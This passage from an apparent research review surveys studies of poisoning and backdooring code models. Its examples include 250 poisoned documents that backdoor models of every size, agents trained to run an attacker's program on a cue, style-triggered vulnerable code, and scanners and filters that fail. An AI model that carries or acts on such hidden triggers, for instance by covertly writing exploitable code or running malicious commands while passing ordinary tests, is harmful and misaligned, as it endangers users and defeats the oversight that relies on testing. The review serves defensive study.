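Scammers publish fake documentation to deceive people, and models may pick it up by accident. Someone could also publish code specifically to change what models write. Researchers have shown that models can learn from such code if it reaches their training data, but they know much less about how often it would.

### What an attacker needs

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the training and gives the victim a finished model. Planting code in repositories is data poisoning, so an experiment in which the attacker trains the model is only weak evidence that planting code would work.

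*Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways an attacker can poison code data. The attacker can propose changes to a popular project and hope that its maintainers accept them, publish new repositories and inflate their popularity, or release an altered copy of an existing dataset. The first two take a lot of work and may fail, so the poisoned share of the data would probably be very low. An altered dataset can contain as much poison as the attacker likes, but developers rarely use datasets from unknown sources.

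The attacker usually wants the model to suggest vulnerable code. If the model does this for everyone, there are many potential victims but also many people who might notice. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose a cue that occurs mainly in one company's or one project's code, so only the target gets the vulnerable suggestions.

For a poisoned file to end in an exploitable program, five things have to happen:

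1. A collector includes the file in a dataset.
2. The file gets through deduplication and filtering.
3. The model learns the behaviour and keeps it through any later training.
4. The cue appears in a user's prompt or code.
5. The user accepts the vulnerable code.

If p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities of these steps, each assuming that the previous ones succeeded, the probability of the whole chain is

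P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅.

If each step had a 50% chance, P would be about 3%. But the attacker can publish many files, and a popular model has millions of users, so the attack can still produce victims even if the last two steps are unlikely for each user. Most experiments test only the third step. The researchers poison the training data themselves and put the cue into the test prompts.

Researchers mainly measure the attack success rate, which is how often the model does what the attacker wants when the input contains the cue. They also check how often it does so without the cue and whether it still performs well on ordinary tasks, since a noticeable decline could reveal the attack.

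### The first attacks on code completion

In 2021, Schuster and colleagues poisoned two code-completion models so that they recommended an insecure form of encryption. *Poison with Style* notes that the attack was not very stealthy, because the models made the insecure recommendation whenever a program used an encryption library. Later researchers developed stealthier attacks.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models with backdoors triggered by a particular phrase. The backdoors survived further training meant to make the models safe, including adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors. The researchers did not introduce the backdoors during pretraining, so the experiment did not show whether poisoned public data could create a lasting one.

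### 250 documents at every model size

The largest experiment on poisoned pretraining data is by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. It used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power, and also trained the two smallest models on half and twice that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The team trained three models for each of the 24 combinations of model size, dataset size and number of poisoned documents, 72 in all.

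The poison taught the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase. To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is. It can be calculated from the average loss L, the quantity that pretraining reduces:

perplexity = exp(L).

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. The researchers let each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the phrase and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably worse. In the models trained on the standard amount of data, 250 or 500 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

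The effect varied somewhat with model size. With 250 documents, the perplexity of the smallest model rose by about 240, and only in the last quarter of training. In the larger models it rose by roughly 400 to 500, starting around the halfway point. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were much closer together.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. Their share of the training data was

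420,000 / 12,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0035%

for the smallest model and

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

for the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length that would take:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
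|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

If attackers need a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the training data, collecting more data makes poisoning easier instead of harder, because the developer takes in text from more places where an attacker could have published something. The smallest version of The Stack v2 has about 87 million files, so 250 poisoned files would be one in 350,000. Nobody has tested whether 250 would be enough to poison a model trained on that dataset.

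Extra clean data doesn't dilute the poison, likely in part because ordinary documents almost never contain the cue, so training on more of them does little to change what the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may make up for any dilution.

In a smaller experiment, they continued training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a cue. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned samples. The number of poisoned samples also mattered most when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a cue, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples.

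Gibberish is much easier to teach than exploitable code. Almost any random text counts as a success, and it doesn't have to make sense in context. Vulnerable code has to run, fit the rest of the program, contain a particular flaw and look normal to a programmer. Anthropic says the researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, whereas testing for vulnerable code usually requires fine-tuning the model first. It also says the same pattern may not hold for backdoors in code, which earlier researchers had found harder to create.

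The 250-document experiment also doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. When the researchers trained the poisoned Pythia model on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened.

### From poisoned pretraining to a working agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tracked the effects of poisoned data through later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer, in three stages: training on example answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

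The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. If an agent can run commands without asking, this removes the fifth step of the chain, since no programmer has to accept anything. The researchers tried two kinds of cue. One was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was ordinary text that the target's own computers would supply. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every task and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once:

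| Parameters | Ordinary text as cue | Rare string as cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The rates for a single attempt are lower. An agent that ran the malicious command on 8% of its attempts at every task would run it at least once in 32 attempts about 93% of the time (1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93). An attacker may need only one success, but a user's risk on any one request is much lower than the rates in the table.

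Clean training did not remove the backdoor. With ordinary text as the cue, the largest model's rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. On tasks without the cue, the poisoned agents ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They also scored about as well as unpoisoned agents on standard tests, so a developer who checked only their abilities would have had no reason to suspect them.

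The poison amounted to 100 million tokens, about 240 times the amount in the 250 documents. The largest model's backdoor still worked occasionally when the researchers reduced the share to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the 250-document experiment. A similar quantity of text may therefore be enough to create a dangerous but unreliable backdoor.

All three models trained on the same amount of data, so exposure to more poison does not explain why the larger ones learned the backdoor better. Leading commercial models have far more than 4 billion parameters, though, and the pattern may not hold at that size. Hu and colleagues also put the poisoned documents into the dataset themselves, so they did not test whether such documents would get through data collection and filtering.

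### Misleading summaries of code

Programmers increasingly use models to summarise proposed changes, and a reviewer who trusts a false summary may approve malicious code. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of attack in 2025 on CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, which are much smaller than today's models. They fine-tuned the models on Java functions and their descriptions. In the poisoned samples, a harmless-looking sentence replaced the description of any function that contained a chosen cue.

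In a training set of 10,000 functions, one poisoned sample had no effect. Ten poisoned samples (0.1%) produced a success rate above 80% in eight of the nine combinations of model and cue type. The researchers then put 20 poisoned samples into larger datasets. Among 300,000 functions, these made up 0.0067%, but with the most effective type of cue the success rate still reached 82.9% for CodeT5 and 61.1% for CodeT5+, while PLBART did not learn the backdoor.

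When they used the full dataset of 454,451 functions, the same 20 samples were much less effective. CodeT5 reached a success rate of 14.1% with one type of cue, and the other five combinations of model (CodeT5 or CodeT5+) and cue type were all below 3%. This doesn't fit a rule that only the number of poisoned samples matters. Twenty may be close to the minimum needed for the attack to work, where small differences in training decide the outcome. CodeT5's success rate with one type of cue was erratic in this way, at about 10% with 250,000 functions and 52% with 300,000.

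In other comparisons, the number of poisoned samples mattered more than their share of the data. Poisoning 0.01% of the samples had no effect when that meant one in 10,000, but it worked on CodeT5 and CodeT5+ when it meant 20 in 200,000.

The training settings also favoured the attack. The researchers trained the models on the data ten times over and updated them after every sample. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the average success rate fell from over 80% to under 5% when they updated the models after every 32 samples instead. Larger batches also made PLBART much worse at writing summaries, so part of the decline may come from poorer learning in general. Developers of large models use far bigger batches, but so did Souly and colleagues, and their backdoors still worked.

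Wang and colleagues tested a defence that looks for training samples that a model represents in an unusual way. It found none of the 8 poisoned samples in a set of 10,000 and none of the 20 in a set of 300,000. The researchers let it flag only one and a half times as many samples as they had poisoned, or 12 in the first set and 30 in the second. A higher limit might have caught some, but it would also have discarded more good code.

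A single repository could supply 20 poisoned samples, since half the repositories in this dataset contributed at least 20 functions. The attacker would still need the dataset's creators to choose that repository.

### Coding style as the cue

A rare phrase is a poor cue for an attack on programmers, because they are unlikely to type it. *Poison with Style* instead uses the formatting of a programmer's existing code as the cue, so programmers who follow a set style provide it without knowing. Many teams use a program that gives all their code the same spacing and line breaks. In a review of 100 popular Python projects, 68% required contributors to follow a set style.

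The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers made a separate poisoned version for each of five weaknesses, using between 13,638 and 32,706 samples. About half of these taught the model to write vulnerable code when it saw the style, and the other half taught it to write secure code when it didn't. They then asked each version to complete functions in real Python files where the weakness could occur, and checked the results with the static analyser CodeQL:

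| Weakness | Poisoned model, with cue | Poisoned model, without cue | Original model, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Access to files outside a folder (CWE-22) | 64.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 95.2% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 35.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% |

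In randomly chosen files, the poisoned models used the vulnerable code less often, at rates from 1.0% for SQL injection to 83.2% for cross-site scripting. Many of these files probably had no natural place for the flaw. The attack also worked on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so it is not limited to small models.

The poisoned models became somewhat worse at programming. The original model solved 85.4% of the HumanEval problems, while the poisoned versions solved 73.8% to 82.9%. The researchers reported an average loss of 5.4%, but the average drop calculated from their scores is 6.0 percentage points on HumanEval and 7.6 on MBPP, another set of short programming problems. A user who compared a poisoned model with the original might well notice the drop.

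Asking the model to avoid the weakness made almost no difference. The researchers tested two further defences on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning it on 8,000 secure programs changed the attack's success rates from 72%–98% to 60%–98%. BEEAR, which is designed to find and suppress the internal effects of a backdoor, left them at 58%–93%. It depends on a cue clearly changing the model's internal activity, but formatting hardly changed that activity. A third method, SVEN, reduced the success rate to about 20%, mainly because almost half of the resulting code no longer compiled.

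These defences all try to change how the model behaves. Checking its output would have worked better in this experiment, because the researchers counted an attack as successful only if CodeQL flagged the code. A programmer who ran the same checks would have received a warning for every successful attack. An attacker could choose flaws that CodeQL doesn't detect, but the experiment did not measure how well a model would learn those.

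In this model poisoning attack, the attacker fine-tunes an open model, publishes it as a secure coding assistant and waits for programmers to download it. The attacker does not have to rely on poisoned code being collected for training and getting through filters, and the model gets no further training unless a user decides to train it.

The researchers' early tests suggest that poisoning through repositories would be harder. When they mixed the thousands of poisoned samples with about 100,000 ordinary ones in a single round of fine-tuning, the models behaved much like the originals. The researchers attributed this to the small proportion of poisoned samples. This is quite different from the 250-document result, possibly because formatting is a subtler cue than a fixed phrase and vulnerable code is harder to learn than gibberish.

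*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, describes a backdoor with an even narrower target. AISLE's models repaired vulnerabilities correctly but added a harmless extra line when the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They recognised the project from its file paths and coding style. This shows that a model can learn to single out one project, but it doesn't show that the model would add a working vulnerability.

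### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents

Developers often build coding agents from parts published by others, such as a dataset of example tasks or a model checkpoint. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft article of 12 November, that both can be poisoned. A developer who uses a poisoned part may end up with an agent that runs an attacker's commands.

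The article concerns post-training, the stages after pretraining in which a developer turns a model into an assistant or agent. Poisoning these stages has some advantages for an attacker over poisoning public repositories, because the datasets are much smaller, so each sample has more influence, and the model goes through less training afterwards that might weaken the backdoor. But the developer has to choose the particular dataset or checkpoint that was poisoned, whereas someone who collects code from all of GitHub doesn't choose each repository individually.

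Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware hidden in a downloaded model's files, which can run as soon as someone loads the model, from poisoning of the model itself. Malware scanners are the first line of defence against hidden malware, but they are little help against poisoning because the harmful behaviour is stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned.

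An attacker who can change a model's weights doesn't need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that researchers turned a capable agent model into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up the network. Advanced AI agents could detect the changes. This attack is a risk for people who download models from strangers, but putting code in a public repository doesn't give an attacker the access it requires.

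### How likely is an attack through repositories?

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which an attacker used repositories to make a leading commercial model write vulnerable code. 0DIN's *Poison in the Pipeline* comes closest. It claims that DeepSeek R1 had learned text from GitHub designed to get around the model's content filters. The evidence was that the text worked without an internet connection, but such text can also work on a model that has never seen it. Commercial models also write scam addresses, but these are not a clear case either, because the models may have produced many of them without having seen them in training.

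Sceptics can also point out that no experiment combined a large model, vulnerable code and a small amount of poison that had to get through real collection and filtering. The largest model that researchers poisoned during pretraining had 13 billion parameters, and it learned to write gibberish. The agents that ran malicious commands had at most 4 billion. The larger models that wrote vulnerable code did so after the attacker had fine-tuned them on a dataset that was half poison.

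Anthropic argues that getting material into a training dataset was already the main difficulty for attackers, more than the number of documents they needed. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Developers also have the advantage of moving second, since they inspect the data and test the model after the attacker has published the poison.

Some of these gaps are less reassuring than they look. Hu and colleagues found that larger models learned the backdoor better, so experiments on small models may underestimate the risk. Any one poisoned file might not be collected for training, but code datasets include millions of repositories, and the usual filters were not designed to find subtle vulnerabilities. When agents run commands without asking, people also have one less chance to notice the problem.

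The lack of known cases is weak evidence because a backdoor is meant to stay hidden. Suppose a cue appears in one in a million ordinary prompts and a developer tests a model on 100,000 of them. The chance that the cue appears even once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

Testers who never raise a false alarm have some chance, q, of noticing a backdoor if there is one. If they find nothing, the odds that the model has a backdoor are multiplied by 1 − q. With q at 9.5% or less, the odds fall by less than a tenth. Someone who thought a backdoor unlikely before the test should still think so, but the test gives them little extra reason to. Methods that examine the model itself can do better than tests that rely on the backdoor's cue happening to appear.

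The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against widespread attacks than against targeted ones. If a popular model regularly gave thousands of programmers the same flaw, some of them would probably find it and tell each other. A backdoor aimed at one company might produce only a few vulnerable functions, and the company's programmers would have little reason to suspect the model, since ordinary models write vulnerable code too.

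Even a flaw that depends on a cue isn't necessarily planted. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes such a pattern in DeepSeek-R1 but treats it as a bias in the model rather than the result of an attack. To show that a backdoor came from a poisoned repository, investigators would need to find the poisoned files in the training data, which is usually secret for commercial models.

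## Cleaning the data and checking trained models

A developer who finds a flawed file in a dataset can repair or delete it. After training, the file's influence is somewhere among billions of parameters, so the developer can only look for its effects.

### Repairing and filtering the dataset

A developer can replace an outdated file in the dataset with its latest version, taken from the same version history that shows the file is outdated. Doing this throughout the full Stack v2 would update about one file in six. Updating a file has an advantage over deleting it, because the model still trains on an example of the task, now with the check that the old version lacked.

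However, more than half of the files in The Stack v2 never changed after they were created, so they have no newer version to replace them, and a copy that a programmer has edited may have a hash that appears nowhere else. If several projects changed the same file in different ways, the developer has to choose between their versions, and the latest may have new bugs or a different licence. Jahanshahi and Mockus counted the outdated files but did not train a model on a repaired dataset, so it is unclear how much replacing those files would improve generated code.

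Static analysers can find flaws that no maintainer has fixed. Filtering with Semgrep reduced the share of flagged functions in one model's output by almost two-thirds, but that experiment could not show how many flaws Semgrep had missed. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, measured this with 1,200 Python snippets, each with an English description. Improta replaced up to 20% of the safe snippets with vulnerable ones that did the same job, then scanned the whole set with Semgrep:

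| Vulnerable share | Vulnerable snippets found | Safe snippets flagged | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none to find | 91 of 1,200 | 0% |
| 5% | 35 of 60 | 80 of 1,140 | 30% |
| 10% | 73 of 120 | 62 of 1,080 | 54% |
| 20% | 149 of 240 | 38 of 960 | 80% |

Semgrep missed about 40% of the vulnerable snippets at every level. It also raised many more false alarms than in the earlier filtering study, probably because Improta's dataset is built around security-related tasks, where the safe and unsafe versions of a program can look very similar. False alarms on such code harm the training data because they remove correct examples of the tasks that programmers often get wrong.

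Deduplication can keep the vulnerable copy of a file and discard the repaired one. Where the file's history is known, updating old copies first avoids this, because the copies become identical and exact deduplication keeps a single repaired one. Exact deduplication does not remove passages that recur in otherwise different files.

Secret scanners search for the standard formats of access keys, for long random strings, and for values that a program stores under names such as "password". They recognise keys with a fixed format fairly reliably, but a short password looks like any other word. When a scanner finds a secret, the developer can mask it or drop the whole file. Masking protects the secret's owner and keeps the rest of the code, but the model is still trained on a program with a password written into it and may learn to write code the same way (CWE-798). Dropping the file avoids this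 but also removes any useful code it contained.

### Looking for planted flaws

An attacker can plant a vulnerable function that is identical to one a careless programmer wrote. Both functions work as described but lack the same check. Only the author's intention differs, and the file doesn't record it. This hardly matters for ordinary cleaning, since a filter that recognises the flaw will remove it either way. But it is a serious problem for detectors that look for unusual code, because a planted flaw that matches a common mistake doesn't stand out.

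Improta's vulnerable snippets simulate this kind of poison. They contain no cue, and they have the same descriptions as the safe versions. Besides Semgrep, Improta tested two methods that train a model on the suspect data and then examine how it represents each sample internally. Spectral signature analysis finds the main directions in which these representations vary and flags the samples that lie furthest out along them. Activation clustering divides the samples into two groups to try to separate the poisoned ones from the rest.

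To compare the methods, Improta used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged samples that are poisoned) and recall R (the share of poisoned samples that the method flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A perfect detector scores 1. With 20% of the data poisoned, spectral signatures scored at most 0.34 and clustering at most 0.40, while Semgrep scored 0.70. Clustering was also unstable. With the same model and no poisoned data, one variant flagged 61% of the samples and another flagged 1%. The three models in the test were small and fairly old, so spectral signatures and clustering might do better on the richer representations of a current model.

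Poison with a cue is easier to find, because the attacker has to add something to the code. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, use the fact that human-written code is repetitive and an inserted cue often doesn't fit its surroundings. Their method, KillBadCode, trains a simple statistical model on a small amount of trusted code. The model predicts each token from the few before it. KillBadCode then removes tokens from the suspect snippets one at a time and checks whether the rest becomes more predictable, which lowers its perplexity. Each token t gets a total score over all the snippets c that contain it:

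score(t) = Σ [perplexity(c) − perplexity(c without t)].

KillBadCode adds up each token's scores across snippets because deleting a normal token can also make a single snippet more predictable, while deleting a cue does so repeatedly. It then discards every sample that contains one of the highest-scoring tokens.

In 20 tests, with five kinds of poison and four programming tasks, KillBadCode found all of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the clean ones on average. The fastest run took five minutes. These are excellent results for poison with a cue, but they are little evidence of how well the method finds vulnerable code without one. It is unlikely to flag a common mistake, because common mistakes are highly predictable.

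The rarity of poison makes detection harder still. As an illustration, suppose a dataset has 100 million files, of which 250 are poisoned, the number that was enough to create a backdoor in the largest pretraining experiment. A detector with 99% recall and a false alarm rate of 1% would flag

0.99 × 250 ≈ 248 poisoned files and

0.01 × 99,999,750 ≈ 1,000,000 clean files.

Only about one flagged file in 4,000 would be poisoned. At one minute per file, checking them all would take roughly 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time work. The developer could instead discard every flagged file. This would remove 1% of the dataset and leave two or three poisoned files, probably too few to have any effect. The detector would therefore be nearly useless for proving an attack but quite good as a filter. Real detectors are much weaker against poison without a cue. Semgrep, with a recall of about 60%,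 would leave about 100 of the 250 poisoned files in the dataset.

Records of where files came from can help when the files' content doesn't reveal a problem. In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *AI Data Security*. It recommends that organisations track the provenance of their training data, use cryptographic hashes to check that the data hasn't changed, and digitally sign trusted versions. It also warns that web content can change between the time a curator lists it and the time somebody downloads it. Git's hashes already give code collectors some of this protection. But a matching hash only proves that a file is the same one the collector chose, so a file that was vulnerable or poisoned from the start will still pass the check.

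### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the resulting model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single example, M the training procedure, which involves some randomness, and S any set of possible trained models. The procedure is differentially private, with the settings ε and δ, if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

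When ε is small, both datasets lead to nearly the same range of models, so the model reveals almost nothing about whether the example was in the data. If we ignore δ, a small allowance for exceptions, one example can make an outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely at ε = 0.1 and 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, which is hardly a guarantee. To meet the bound, developers cap each example's influence on every training step and then add random noise to the combined update.

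Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, applied this method to six open code models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model once normally and three times with differential privacy, at ε = 10, 1 and 0.1. The data came from 25 popular Python repositories newer than the models, so the models could not have memorised the code earlier. They then gave each model the first halves of 3,000 passages and let it try five times to produce each second half. They counted exact and close matches, leaving out passages that the model could reproduce before fine-tuning.

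Frequent and simple passages were the most likely to be memorised, and differential privacy reduced their memorisation the most. Even at ε = 10, memorisation of licence text fell by about 70% and that of import statements, the lines that load libraries, by almost 100%. Memorisation of control flow, such as loops and conditions, fell by only about 20%. Smaller values of ε brought little further improvement. The effect at ε = 10 can be large despite the weak guarantee because the guarantee covers the worst case, while the researchers measured typical passages.

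The private models did not score significantly worse on HumanEval or on 45 problems taken from the training repositories, although their perplexity on unseen code rose slightly. Training time and energy use did not increase significantly either. However, with six pairs of models, the statistical test that Catal and colleagues used can only find a significant difference if all six change in the same direction, so it would have missed a moderate loss of coding ability in four or five of them. The test's smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁶ ≈ 0.031, which is the value they report for the drop in memorisation. The experiment also covered only fine-tuning on 2.6 million tokens, so it doesn't show how differential privacy would affect pretraining.

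Catal and colleagues did not test poisoning. The formal guarantee offers little protection against it, because the factor grows to e^(kε) for k examples. For 250 poisoned documents at ε = 0.1, that is e^25, or about 72 billion. The cap and the noise might still weaken a backdoor in practice, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. Differential privacy also lets a model learn patterns that many examples share, so it can suppress a password that appears in one file but won't remove a mistake that thousands of programmers make.

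### Scanning a trained model for backdoors

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that needs only the model's files and no knowledge of the backdoor. The scanner first gets the model to write text without a real request, since models with backdoors tend to have memorised the poisoned examples. It then collects fragments that recur in this text and tests each as a possible cue. The model tends to process a real cue separately from the rest of the prompt, and the cue makes the output more predictable and changes the answer. Finally, the scanner adds the ten most suspicious fragments to ordinary requests and measures how much the model's behaviour changes.

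The researchers tested it on 47 models with backdoors, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. In most of them the cue produced a fixed sentence, and in six it produced insecure code:

| Effect of the backdoor | Model | Tested | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
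| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors (88%) and five of the six that produced insecure code. An insecure-code backdoor counted as found if a fragment at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code, as measured by CodeQL. In one case, the fragment did this without resembling the real cue. Many backdoors respond to part of their cue, so the scanner doesn't have to recover all of it.

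The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The poisoned models may also have been unusually easy to catch, because half of their fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which made the poison easy to memorise. The researchers did not test models poisoned during pretraining, where a few hundred poisoned documents among billions of tokens might leave much fainter traces.

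Microsoft says the scanner can't check a commercial model that is only available over the internet, works best when the backdoor has a fixed output, and may miss some types of backdoor, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models. The company recommends it as one of several layers of defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied fixed cues. A cue that depends on context, such as the coding style in *Poison with Style*, may not appear in the model's output as a recurring fragment.

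A later experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) supports this concern. The tested model had a backdoor that responded to a certain way of talking about a topic. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a request, only one related to the topic, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The texts were very short, and the experiment covered only random sampling, not the full scanner. Still, a scanner that looks for recurring fragments is unlikely to find much if the topic comes up only once.

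Models that search for code need a different check. Attackers can poison them so that a common word in a query moves vulnerable code up the results. *MT4DP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces such words with rarer synonyms and flags the query if the ranking changes too much. On average, only 19% of the queries it flagged were poisoned. Its F1 score was 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the best earlier method. False alarms were common partly because rewording a query also changes the rankings of clean models. In a preliminary test, it moved results by an average of 87 places in a clean model and 101 in a poisoned one.

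### Cues that nobody planted

Even a real cue doesn't prove that there was an attack. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for variable and function names that change the answers of six ordinary code models, from CodeBERT to GPT-3.5. They found such names across a range of models and tasks and call the effect a natural backdoor.

Its strength varied widely between models. When UniXcoder judged whether code was defective, the names changed 68% of the answers that the researchers tried to flip, compared with 6% for CodeT5. These models were right only 60% to 66% of the time to begin with, so some of their answers may have been easy to change. In written summaries, the names turned a chosen word into its opposite in 5% of cases for StarCoder and 7% for DeepSeek-Coder. To study GPT-3.5, whose weights are secret, the researchers trained a small model to imitate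 it and searched that model for cues. They tried three of these cues on GPT-3.5, and one worked, in 12% of cases.

The training data seems to be at least part of the cause. If a name appears unusually often in code with a certain label or description, a model can learn to rely on the name instead of the code itself. Each cue that the researchers examined for this contained at least one such name, and removing that name weakened the cue far more than removing another part. Changing the training settings, such as the learning rate or the number of passes over the data, made little difference. Some cues also worked on several models trained on the same dataset.

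Most defences against planted backdoors gave inconsistent results against natural cues. When CodeBERT was used to detect defects, attacks using these cues succeeded 38% of the time without a defence, 24% after the training data was filtered with activation clustering, and 44% after it was filtered with KillBadCode. Further training on examples that pair a cue with the correct answer reduced the rate to 2%. But this only works for known cues, and no search is sure to find them all.

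A scanner alarm is a reason to examine the training data, but it does not prove sabotage. The experiments covered judging, searching, summarising and repairing code. They do not show that natural cues make a current model write vulnerable programs.

### Checking the code that models write

Checks on generated code can catch a flaw whether the model memorised it, learned it from thousands of examples or picked it up from an attacker. A programmer can run static analysers, ordinary tests and a secret scanner on the model's code as on anyone else's, with the same limits. Judging by Improta's test, Semgrep would miss about 40% of the vulnerable snippets in security-related code and flag about eight out of 100 safe ones. But a programmer can review eight functions much more easily than a million training files, and knows what the program is supposed to do.

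Web addresses need a separate check, because a program that sends money to a scam site may have no flaw that an analyser would detect. Chen, Saba and colleagues recommend looking up each address in a scam database. This catches known scams, but it misses a domain that is harmless when the model writes the program and that a criminal registers before somebody runs it.

A company can avoid this gap by allowing programs to contact only approved addresses and install only approved packages, but programmers then have to wait for approval whenever they need a new address or package. For agents that run their own code, these restrictions have to be in place before the agent starts, because a warning afterwards would come too late to prevent a payment or the theft of a password.

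## Licences: how they are lost in collection and what courts have decided

None of these checks can show a developer who wrote a piece of code or what its licence requires. That information is usually in a comment at the top of the file or in one licence file for the whole project, so a programmer can easily copy the code without it.

### How a file changes its licence

Suppose a programmer writes a sorting routine for a project under the GPL, a copyleft licence. The file has no licence notice because the project's LICENSE file covers the whole project. Someone else copies the file into a photo app under the MIT licence, which is permissive. BigCode labelled files by the licence of the repository they were found in, so the sorting routine gets the MIT label. The programmer never agreed to those terms, but nothing in the dataset distinguishes this label from a correct one.

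Jahanshahi and Mockus looked for such cases in The Stack v2, using the same version histories in which they had found vulnerable files. When a blob appeared in several projects, they took the project with the earliest commit as its origin and compared it with the project the dataset recorded. They compared the licences if the two projects differed.

In the full dataset, 90.3 million blobs (15.49%) appeared in more than one project. For 67.41% of these, or 60.9 million, the dataset recorded a project other than the origin. The licence status differed for 36.90% of those, or 22.5 million:

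| Licence in the dataset | Licence of the original project | Full dataset | Smallest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | None | 10,257,891 | 721,920 |
| None | Permissive | 9,309,959 | 658,085 |
| None | Restrictive | 1,868,500 | 193,358 |
| Permissive | Restrictive | 1,024,095 | 92,633 |
| All differences | | 22,460,445 | 1,665,996 |

About 2.9 million blobs in the full dataset and 286,000 in the smallest version therefore trace back to projects with restrictive licences. As shares of each version, that is

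2,892,595 / 582,933,549 ≈ 0.50% and

285,991 / 87,175,702 ≈ 0.33%.

About a third of these blobs have a permissive label, as the sorting routine does. BigCode found no licence for the rest and kept them because its rules allowed it. A team that accepts only files with a known licence, as the Pharo researchers did, would have excluded them without having to trace any.

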